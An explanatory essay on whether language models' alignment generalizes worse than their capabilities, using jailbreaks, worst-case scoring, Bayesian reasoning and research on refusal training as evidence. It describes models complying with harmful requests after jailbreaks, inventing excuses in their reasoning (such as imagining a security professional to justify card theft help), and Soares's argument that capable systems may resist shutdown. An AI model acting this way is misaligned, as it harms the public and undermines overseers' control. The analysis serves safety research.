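# Holding AI capabilities to an adversarial worst-case standard

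## What is being compared, and the two ways of scoring it

AI safety researchers distinguish a system's *capability* from its *alignment*. Capability, or skill, is how well the system can do a task when it is trying to do it. For example, a chess program that overlooks a winning move lacks capability. Alignment is whether the system aims at what its developers and users intend, which includes following the rules they gave it. A coding assistant lacks alignment if it could repair a faulty program but instead deletes the tests that expose the fault.

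People who test AI systems usually hold skill and alignment to different standards. On a mathematics benchmark, they report the share of problems a model solves on average, or its best result over several tries. In a safety test, they often check whether an attacker can make the model misbehave even once. Language models regularly fail the safety test, and some researchers conclude that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations less well than skill does. Whether that follows depends partly on how well skill would hold up under the same kind of attack.

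Alignment and capability overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. Its developers intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is more capable and also does more of what they intend. Some methods also apply to both. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate between AI systems as a way to improve alignment, and it also made image classification more accurate. A rough test that works in most cases is whether the system could have done what was intended if it had tried. If it could, the failure is one of alignment.

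For language models, the distinction follows the order of training. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two stages. Developers first train a model on enormous datasets to imitate patterns in human language and reasoning. This gives the model most of its usefulness but also exposes it to human cheating, bias and overconfidence. In post-training, they use feedback and rewards to push it toward outputs that seem more helpful, though they may reward the wrong thing. *Refusal training*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what this training taught it to refuse.

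### The claim that capabilities generalize further, and its reversal

A trained behaviour *generalizes* when the system keeps it on inputs unlike those in its training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that some future system will become able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats, and that its alignment will then turn out to have been shallow. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn".

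Soares's reason is that good thinking forms something like an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies them all, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum. Training therefore tends toward the same skills from many starting points. But what the system optimizes for is a free parameter, and no comparable pull draws it toward what the developers wanted. Soares adds that skill may erode alignment, since a system good at pursuing almost any goal has reasons to avoid a shutdown that would interrupt the pursuit. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to spread their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire as means to that end. Once their descendants could reason abstractly, they went to the moon and invented condoms, but they did not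 start caring about spreading their genes for its own sake.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a later restatement written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, explains the mechanism with more ordinary examples. If flawed training data leaves a model with the habit of starting its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2, the wrong number will eventually break some code or spoil a bridge simulation, and a reasonably clever model will find the error. If flawed data instead leaves the model with a mild desire to make people depend on it, nothing breaks. The model may notice the desire, but whether it tries to remove it depends on its other desires, which came from the same imperfect training.

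Small-scale evidence suggests that the parameter is loose. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports training models on synthetic documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which documents came before. This supports Soares on one point, since the same alignment examples did not determine what the models learned from them. It also shows that developers can set the parameter on purpose, a more hopeful result than his argument would suggest, though the models were far from any sharp left turn.

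Beren Millidge (2024) argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one model, the *reward model*, learns to score outputs as people would, and a second model, the *policy*, learns to produce outputs that score well. Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper on this method that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge thinks this holds quite broadly, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models work even though they are often just a small layer on top of a large model. A cautious judge can treat an outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas an agent that is unsure how to act has no such safe default. In complexity theory, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. People criticize far more than they accomplish, and young children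 know what they want well before they can get it. Millidge also argues that a general model of the world learns human values almost automatically, since people write about them constantly.

Soares and Millidge mean different things by "generalize further". Soares is asking which aim ends up steering a system after its skills have grown enormously. Millidge is comparing how many situations a system can judge correctly with how many it can steer. Both could be right about the same system, which might give excellent answers about what people value while pursuing something else. Soares says in advance that he would not find it reassuring if language models handled moral questions as well as any others. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a system's ability to judge controls its behaviour. Millidge is tentative on this point and writes that he does not fully understand how values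 get instilled in the parts of an agent that act without explicit planning. He also concedes that reward models may have adversarial failure modes, which a strong policy could find if it optimized directly against them. A reward model can therefore generalize well on average and still judge some inputs very badly.

### How jailbreaks entered the dispute

Soares's prediction concerns systems more capable than any he could examine in 2022, but jailbreaks seemed to offer an immediate test of something similar. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) argues that if alignment is ever easy, it should be easy to get models to follow the rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm. The rule is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced afterwards, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make it stick.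 Yet people still get round it, often within days of a model's release. The post classes this as *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains capable on new inputs but pursues an unintended goal.

Much of the technical literature makes the same connection without arguing for it. In a 2026 study of AI agents that carry out alignment training, Anthropic lists complying with a jailbreak among common alignment failures, alongside deception and sycophancy. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, treats a lower attack success rate (the share of attacks that work) as stronger alignment. In a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning for beneficial behaviour, OpenAI aims for aligned behaviour that holds up across contexts and under adversarial pressure.

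These measurements are different and can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measures generalization by distance from the training data, with no attacker involved. Early alignment training changed a model's behaviour on tests close to that data, but the effect faded on more realistic tests. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of language models' safety and security, uses the spread of a model's scores across the categories within a test. It concludes that alignment training resembles overfitting, because refusals rise on the scenarios that training covered while models remain open to adversarial rewording. But on its own measure of spread, the safety-alignment tests were among the most even, with an average gap of 16.8 between a model's best and worst category, against 35.8 for the adversarial-robustness tests. Refusal can be fairly uniform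 across topics and still fail against a determined attacker, so one has to write out the scores to say which kind of generalization has failed.

### Average-case and worst-case scores

Let $f$ be the system and $x$ an input, such as a mathematics problem or a harmful request. Let $s(f,x)$ be the score for the system's response, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. For a problem, success is the right answer; for a harmful request, it is a refusal. Let $D$ be the ordinary distribution of inputs, meaning the mix that the test designer regards as typical. The *average-case score* is

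$$A(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(f,x)\big],$$

the mean score over inputs drawn from $D$. For the *worst-case score*, let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker may substitute for it, including $x$ itself. Then

$$W(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in\Delta(x)} s(f,x')\Big].$$

The input $x$ still comes from the natural distribution, but an attacker now picks the version of it on which the system scores lowest. The score $W$ is the mean of these lowest scores. $W$ can never exceed $A$, because the attacker can always leave $x$ unchanged.

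The second formula comes from work on image classifiers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) wrote it in terms of error, so their attacker maximizes it, whereas the attacker here minimizes the score. They then trained the classifier to make the worst-case error as small as possible. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which the system learns from attacks that succeed against it.

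Two systems with the same average-case score can have different worst-case scores. For example, a system might be tested on 100 problems, each with ten equally common wordings, and fail on 20 of the 1,000 versions. Its average-case score is 0.98. If the 20 failures are all the wordings of two problems, the attacker gains nothing by choosing the wording, and the worst-case score is also 0.98. If the failures are single wordings of 20 different problems, the attacker can choose the failing wording for each of those problems, and the worst-case score drops to 0.80.

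A worst-case score is meaningful only once someone has specified which changes the attacker may make, how large the attack budget is, and what counts as failure. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such a specification a *threat model*, made up of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because without it, the claim that a system is robust is either unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say afterwards that any successful attack was not allowed, or trivially false, since an attacker with unlimited powers can always win.

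Tests of skill and tests of safety tend to allow the attacker different changes. A fair change to a mathematics problem must leave the right answer the same, or computable by the same method, so the attacker is limited to changes like new names and numbers. An attacker playing against a Go program may make any legal move, and one trying to get past a refusal may usually write any text, as long as the request in it is still harmful. Allowing more changes can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so a model can look worse at refusing than at arithmetic only because the testers allowed the attacker more changes.

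The *attack budget* covers the tries, computation and access that the attacker gets. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale of access from white-box, where the attacker can see the whole model and its defences, to no-box, where the attacker knows nothing about the model and can't interact with it directly. White-box tests are the most common in research on adversarial robustness because they permit the strongest attacks and so give the most accurate measurement. The formula for $W$ assumes an attacker who always finds the worst input. Real attackers may miss it, so a measured worst-case score is an upper limit on the true one and can fall when someone tries harder. How much a failure matters in practice also depends on the budget needed to find it. A commenter on the 2026 jailbreaking post observed that cryptography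 has adversarial inputs too, namely the correct passwords, and that systems stay secure because finding one is too hard.

Failure is easy to define for a problem with a numerical answer, but harder to define for a harmful request. A tester has to decide how to score a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful, or one that refuses but reveals half the answer. A strict grader and a lenient one can report quite different attack success rates for the same replies.

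Some researchers explicitly defend the custom of using $A$ for skill and something like $W$ for safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates capabilities and optimizes average performance, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do and bound the worst case. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Alignment researchers do not always follow the custom. Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample. The sample was very small and coded by one person, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

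### Scoring at the ceiling and at the floor

The same gap in standards appears without any clever attacker, merely from letting a system try more than once. Suppose that a system succeeds on each try with probability $p$, and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the next. Over $k$ tries:

- the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$;
- the chance of success every time is $p^k$;
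- the chance of at least one failure is $1-p^k$.

Scoring *at the ceiling* gives credit if at least one try succeeds, while scoring *at the floor* gives credit only if every try succeeds. With 50 tries, the formulas give the following values.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 50 | Success all 50 times | At least one failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
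| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the row for 0.98, the chance that the system fails all 50 tries is $0.02^{50}$, or about one in $10^{85}$, so its ceiling is practically perfect. At the floor, it succeeds on all 50 tries only 36% of the time, and by the 35th try it is more likely than not to have failed at least once. If the task is solving a certain kind of equation, a developer can report that the model almost always solves it given 50 tries. If the task is refusing a certain kind of harmful request, a critic can report that 50 tries break the model's safety in 64% of cases. Both reports are true, and both describe a model that succeeds on 98% of individual tries. With the scoring methods swapped, the model is almost certain to refuse at least once in 50 tries and has a 64% chance of getting the equation wrong at least once. Nobody reports results like that,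 and for refusals there is a good reason, since an attacker who gets one harmful answer can keep it and ignore the 49 refusals. Similarly, a user with a reliable way to check solutions to the equation can keep one that works. Without such a check, the ceiling is of little use, because the user cannot tell which of the 50 answers to trust.

The top row shows that the ceiling can be generous, since a system that fails 19 times out of 20 still scores 92%. The floor is severe to about the same degree. To have a 95% chance of succeeding on all 50 tries, a system needs a success rate of roughly 99.9% on each one. At that rate, its chance of succeeding on all of 1,000 tries is 37%.

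This arithmetic assumes that tries are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. If a model is set to always give the same output for the same input, for example, 50 identical tries are equivalent to one. Difficulty also varies between problems. A score of 0.98 might mean that the model solves every problem 98% of the time, or that it always solves 98 problems in 100 and never solves the other two. In the second case, repeating a problem doesn't change the result, so the chance of succeeding on all 50 tries at a randomly chosen problem is 0.98 instead of 0.36. For other mixtures of easy and hard problems, the chance is between these two values.

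Attackers push the figure the other way, because they vary their requests and learn from what almost worked. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 49 of its 50 possible wordings and always complies with the last. Its average success rate over the wordings is 0.98, as before, but an attacker who can try all 50 is certain to succeed, whereas the formula for independent tries gives a 64% chance. An attacker who can use the failures to guess which wording will work will need fewer than 50 tries.

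## The case that jailbreaks show a failure of alignment in particular

Repeated tries raise the chance of at least one failure in the same way whether a model is solving equations or refusing requests. On one view, refusals would still do worse under an equal attack, because jailbreaks expose a defect in what models have learned to aim at. Most of the case for this view comes from two writers. Jérémy Andréoletti's *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (February 2026) infers the defect from the record of jailbreaks. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), by the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, explains why good aims should carry over to new situations less well than skill does.

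### A rule that should have been easy to learn

Andréoletti argues against *alignment by default*, the expectation that capable systems will pick up ordinary human values without much special effort. Andréoletti attributes this view to Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike, among others. In Andréoletti's account, they reason that language models already discuss moral questions well and that human values appear throughout the text they learn from. A sufficiently capable learner should therefore converge on those values, and alignment should get easier as models grow.

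Andréoletti takes as a test case the rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm, and considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital. When a model complies with a borderline request, the people who rated its answers in training may have disagreed about such cases or rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call *outer misalignment*. But no rater marked a nerve agent recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was right for flagrant requests. That leaves *inner misalignment*, in which the signal is right but the system still learns some other aim that produced the same behaviour during training.

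Neglect is also an unlikely explanation, since developers have reinforced this simple rule heavily and have money at stake. Andréoletti grants that the internet contains gratuitous cruelty as well as good examples, but the cruelty is a tiny share of the whole. Believers in alignment by default hold that the good examples are plentiful enough.

Models still break the rule when attacked. Many of the attacks Andréoletti lists change only the form of a request, and anyone who understood the rule would see that it was the same request. When developers train against one family of attacks, attackers find another. Andréoletti already took inner misalignment seriously, but was still surprised by how badly the models generalize here.

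The post concludes that the models learned narrow habits that match the rule on requests seen in training but not on other requests, which is why it calls jailbreaks goal misgeneralization. Jailbreaks also count as evidence against alignment by default, since learners are unlikely to converge naturally on a value that fails to take hold under such good conditions. Andréoletti admits that the test is lopsided. If developers finally stopped jailbreaks, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken them years of trial and error.

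Replying to a commenter who thinks that many jailbreaks merely switch the model to a different persona, Andréoletti narrowed the claim to one that is much easier to defend than the post's title. Andréoletti maintained that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, but split alignment by default into two predictions. The first is that developers can easily give a model's usual character good values. The second is that they can easily make that character dominate, even under realistic attack. Andréoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second prediction and only weak evidence against the first.

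### Models that recognize the harm and help anyway

One objection is that jailbreaks may show only a lack of adversarial robustness, since neural networks in general do badly on inputs chosen to defeat them. Andréoletti answers in a footnote that this does not fit models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". A comparison with image classifiers supports this answer. When an attacker alters a photograph so that a classifier takes a cat for a dog, the classifier no longer identifies what is in the picture. If a jailbroken model still recognizes that a request is harmful but complies, the attack would have defeated the model's alignment without defeating its ability to recognize harm.

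Some evidence from inside the models supports this. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the harm. Certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Even retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late stages of processing, and *HARC* hypothesizes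 that some jailbreaks exploit this gap.

Models can also stop refusing harmful requests without any attacker present. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined models that had been given further training in mathematical or coding reasoning, using only harmless data. On a set of 313 harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the retrained models did so 60–95% of the time. Yet when asked whether the same requests were safe, the retrained models labelled them unsafe with 95–99% accuracy. In many of the unsafe cases, the models' written reasoning included an excuse that the user had not given. For example, in response to a request about stealing customers' card details, one model's reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences.

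It is less clear that these models knew the request was harmful when they answered it. Yong and Bach found that the internal signal of harmfulness weakened as the excuses accumulated, and that refusals returned when they artificially strengthened the signal. A model can evidently classify a request correctly when asked, yet register the harm only faintly by the time it replies. The jailbreak evidence has a different gap, because those attackers were trying to defeat the refusal and had no reason to attack the model's recognition of harm. The fact that this recognition survived is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare under an equally determined attack.

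### Skill as a broad target

Bushnaq's essay explains why a model might gain skill without gaining good aims. Training almost never works the way its designers imagine. The labels contain errors, the software has bugs, and the learner finds strategies that nobody considered. Models still gain general skill despite these problems, because it helps with nearly every task. If developers want a model to memorize weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will know more than it did before. A model that learns to deceive its supervisor has probably become cleverer in the process.

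Good aims have no such margin for error. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. Bushnaq thinks training can select against the right aim even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. A system with something like human empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems is the best use of its time. It would then score slightly lower than a system without such concerns, and training would favour the more single-minded one. Bushnaq expects the problem to grow as developers rely more on long, open-ended training tasks, where it is harder to predict which aims will earn the most reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, contains an older form of the worry, that human ratings are an unreliable guide to whether an output was aligned because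 an output that fools the rater can earn the same rating as one that deserves it.

None of this is about jailbreaks, and Bushnaq's diagnosis differs from Andréoletti's. Andréoletti holds that the training signal was right but the model drew too narrow a lesson from it. Bushnaq holds that the signal itself is usually a little wrong, and writes that the main obstacle is not models overfitting their training data and ending up confused about what their supervisors want.

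The two accounts are compatible if a signal counts as imprecise when it is correct on every example but covers too few kinds of example. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the result *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's skills, learned from an enormous range of text, extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Nearly all of a model's training teaches it to understand and answer, but it learns to refuse only where someone has deliberately taught it to.

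One of Yong and Bach's models lost most of its refusals after training on only about 1,000 reasoning examples, none of which concerned safety. When Yong and Bach included about 50 examples of reasoning about safety, the resulting model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in their tests and kept its reasoning ability. So refusal had to be taught deliberately, as Bushnaq would expect, but this took very few examples. But the requests in those tests were undisguised, and the same 50 examples might do much less against a determined attacker.

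### How errors of skill get repaired

Bushnaq's other argument is about what happens to a flaw that training leaves in a model, such as a habit of starting the answers to logarithm problems with a 2. The model in this example has also learned a general method for calculating logarithms, since it still has to get the other digits right. If asked for the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.912, it might write 2.912.

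If the model checks this by raising $e$ to the power of its answer, it gets about 18.4 instead of 50. In Bushnaq's version the evidence is less direct, such as broken code or a faulty bridge simulation. A capable model trying to get the simulation to work will trace the fault back to the logarithm and recalculate it, overriding its tendency to begin with a 2. It may also catch the mistake before writing anything down. This doesn't require a trainer to intervene, only that the flaw be small enough for the model to still think clearly about what went wrong.

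*AGI Ruin* had made the same point earlier with the phrase "reality hits back". Someone with a false belief makes predictions that fail, but an aim that scored perfectly in training and goes wrong in other situations produces no failed prediction to reveal the problem.

In Bushnaq's parallel case, even a model that noticed its wish to make people dependent on it might not give the wish up. It might instead decide to stop being nice, or merge the two into a new trait that nobody intended. Bushnaq agrees that a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others. Humans show the same contrast. Students try to calm the rush of adrenaline that helped our ancestors escape from tigers, because it now spoils mathematics exams and they want to pass. But few people try to correct their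 indifference to spreading their genes, the gap that Soares pointed to.

Experiments on language models partly support the claim about skill. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of models of many sizes. Every model showed some ability to notice and correct them, including models whose developers had not advertised any training in self-correction, but all except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave models a wrong first step as if it were their own. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, but a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was unaffected. This result is consistent with self-correction improving with capability, but it comes from a single model.

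Other results make the repair look more fragile. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changing only the style of a reasoning step could impair a model's recovery, so superficial changes can disturb skill as well as refusals. Earlier studies, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes them, found that models need outside feedback and do not reliably correct a finished answer when only asked to review it. This is less of a problem for Bushnaq than it may seem, because in the logarithm example the broken code or failing bridge provides that feedback.

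The closest experiment on aims tests whether a rule can withstand training that rewards breaking it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten in one particular style. Within 60 steps of this training, the share of such requests that an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The models that had learned the constitution had reached 60% by then, and they roughly matched the ordinary copy after 120 steps. A model that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the training about as well, so the rule itself seems to have contributed little.

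The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the ordinary copy. They used their skill to reinterpret the rule, whereas Bushnaq's logarithm model would have used it to find the fault. But the training rewarded harmful answers as correct, and a model rewarded for wrong sums would presumably learn to produce them too. Khursheed and colleagues did not run that experiment. Some of the alignment training also lasted, since lying rose much less in the constitution-trained models than in the ordinary one after the same opposing training.

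### What the view predicts

Andréoletti compares a model's refusals with what a person would do, and the comparison that would settle the matter is with the model's own skill. Suppose that testers give one model a set of problems and a set of harmful requests, and allow the attacker the same kinds of change and the same budget for each. With $A$ for the average-case score and $W$ for the worst-case score, the loss caused by the attack is $L=A-W$, and the view predicts

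$$L_{\text{refusal}}>L_{\text{skill}}.$$

Suppose a model solves 95% of ordinary problems and refuses 95% of ordinary harmful requests, but under attack it solves 90% of the problems and refuses only 40% of the requests. Subtracting the score under attack, $W$, from the ordinary score, $A$, gives a loss of 0.05 for problem-solving and 0.55 for refusal. The subtraction is needed because a model that was already poor at the problems would have a low $W$ even if the attack had no effect.

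Bushnaq's two arguments predict slightly different ways in which skill would hold up better than alignment. If skill is a broad target, it should hold up on the first try, because training has left fewer kinds of problem uncovered. If skill is self-correcting, it may fail at first and then recover once the model can run its code or substitute its answer back into the equation. A test that allows one answer and no checking would miss that recovery. A chance to reconsider should do less to restore a refusal, since nothing in the outcome marks compliance as an error. Consistent with this, Khursheed and colleagues found that reminding their models of the constitution left harmful answers far above their original level, though by then training had been rewarding the opposite behaviour. Bushnaq's view also implies that the gap should widen as models become more capable, because a better reasoner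 catches more of its own mistakes without gaining any new reason to correct its aims.

If the two losses were about equal, jailbreaks would still show that models have not learned the rule as their developers meant it. But by the same standard, the models would not have learned arithmetic properly either, and Andréoletti would need another reason to single out alignment, such as the evidence that models recognize the harm while helping. This would weaken Bushnaq's argument much less, because it never relies on jailbreaks and concerns what a system wants, which a refusal test measures only indirectly. A model could withstand every jailbreak anyone tried and still have a mild wish to make its users depend on it. Undermining the self-correction argument would require evidence that capable models fail to repair their mistakes even when they can see the consequences, or that they reliably repair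 their aims without being trained to.

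## The case that jailbreaks show a weakness alignment shares with skill

According to the *parity view*, jailbreaks may show only a lack of adversarial robustness, a possibility that Andréoletti dismissed. The view holds that learned systems of every kind break when someone searches hard enough for their failures, so jailbreaks are weak evidence about alignment in particular until someone has searched equally hard for failures of skill.

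### Why a search should find failures of either kind

Training corrects a model only on the inputs it includes, which are a tiny sample of the possible ones. A 20-word question in which each word has five interchangeable forms has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion. A model that fails on one version in a billion would look perfect on any ordinary benchmark, yet it would fail on about 95,000 versions, probably none of which will ever appear in training. The same calculation applies to a test of skill, where the right response might be a number, and to a test of alignment, where it might be a refusal.

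An attacker guessing at random would need about a billion tries to find one of those versions, but an attacker who can learn from near misses may need far fewer.

People have also searched much harder for jailbreaks than for ways to make models fail at tasks they can normally do. A jailbreak gets someone an answer that the developer wanted to withhold, while making a model botch a sum usually gets them only a wrong sum. Known jailbreaks might therefore outnumber known attacks on skill because people have looked harder for them. When researchers made a sustained attack on the skill of Go programs that play better than any human, they found ways to beat the programs.

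The best-known failures of this kind are in image recognition. As Nature (2024) recounts, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photograph of a panda that a neural network had identified correctly and added a small amount of calculated noise. People could not see the difference, but the network now confidently classified the animal as a gibbon. The network had no rules to follow or user to obey, so it's hard to see the mistake as anything but a failure of skill.

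Reading tests gave a similar result. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added a distracting sentence to the passages in a standard reading comprehension test. The sentence resembled the question but did not change the right answer. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%.

Those models are long out of date, but image classifiers have remained vulnerable even on CIFAR-10, a small, simple benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. Good classifiers label nearly all of the unaltered photographs correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks that may alter each image only slightly, which was a record at the time by about three points.

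The remaining 26% overstates the weakness, because people also misclassified many of the altered images that the classifier got wrong. In those cases the attack had spoiled the image itself, much as a careless change to a mathematics problem can alter its answer. The researchers also found that more computation and better training data improved robustness, but only up to a limit.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking such defences, compares language models with image classifiers. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) treated jailbreaks as adversarial examples and asked whether aligned models stay aligned on worst-case inputs. Carlini later said that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned, but that people can then rephrase the question until it answers (quoted in Willison, 2024). This reminded Carlini of image classification,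 where researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress on one simple objective.

Carlini does not claim parity, however, and tells the audience that they have "a harder problem". *Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) attributes much of the slow progress in robustness to researchers concentrating on benchmark numbers and proposing makeshift defences that relied on attackers not knowing how they worked. If that is right, some of the fragility may be curable, though skill and alignment would still share it for now.

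### How much a jailbreak should change someone's mind

The parity view is easiest to assess as a claim about evidence. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that alignment generalizes less far than skill, and let $P$ be the hypothesis that both break about equally under search. After an observation $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(D\mid E)}{\Pr(P\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(E\mid D)}{\Pr(E\mid P)}\times\frac{\Pr(D)}{\Pr(P)}.$$

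The first fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the observation than the other did. An observation that both hypotheses predicted with near certainty has a ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds, however alarming it is.

The table applies the rule to someone who starts with even odds between $D$ and $P$. The probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

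| Observation | Probability under $D$ | Probability under $P$ | Resulting probability of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find jailbreaks | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Refusals break, but equal attacks on skill fail | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| The same test has any other result | 0.40 | 0.90 | 31% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so learning that jailbreaks exist raises a probability of 50% only to 51%. In the second row, the ratio is six to one, because the observation includes a test of skill, for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

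More jailbreaks add little evidence because they are not independent. Once people know that persistent attackers can break refusals, both hypotheses predict that they will do so again. If 100 jailbreaks were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, together they would multiply the odds by about 50.

The third row follows from the second, because if one result of a test would count in favour of $D$, the absence of that result has to count against it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, makes the related complaint that some people in debates over alignment change their minds a great deal when alignment fails but learn nothing from how easy it has been to get reasonably good assistants. Carlsmith also suggests that alignment may resemble image classification, where systems make bizarre mistakes on adversarial inputs but generalize decently to other unfamiliar ones. Neither point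 is quite the parity argument, since Carlsmith does not claim that skill would break as easily as alignment.

Andréoletti could reply that the first row leaves out the most telling detail, which is how little effort the successful disguises took. Andréoletti found this surprising. Suppose that such easy jailbreaks had a probability of 0.9 under $D$ but only 0.6 under $P$. The odds would then move to three to two, or 60%. To resist this, someone who holds the parity view has to expect equally easy changes to disturb skill. The distracting sentences in the reading tests give some support for that, but the models they disturbed were much weaker than those people use now.

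In *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the argument from jailbreaks for a different reason. They argue that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling AI, so it cannot show that AI is hard to control. Pope adds elsewhere that a model typically does what the last person to apply a control technique wanted. Sam Marks replied in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a developer who wanted a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input, has failed if a little adversarial pressure produces some, even though the attacker has succeeded.

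Marks's reply seems right if alignment includes following the developer's rules. Belrose and Pope's point is about whether people can steer a model, and it leaves open whether the model's refusals are more fragile than its skill.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved about prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a model's bad behaviour however rare it was to begin with. This theorem may seem to establish parity without any experiments. The assumptions matter because people often report the result as stronger than it is.

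Wolf and colleagues assign every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They treat a language model as a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over text and split it into two components:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is the badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$. A model might contain both because it learned from many kinds of writers, some polite and some abusive. Alignment training can make $\alpha$ very small, but the theorem applies as long as $\alpha$ is above zero.

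A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

If the bad component would be much more likely than the rest of the model to produce the prompt, the model's next sentence will probably come from that component.

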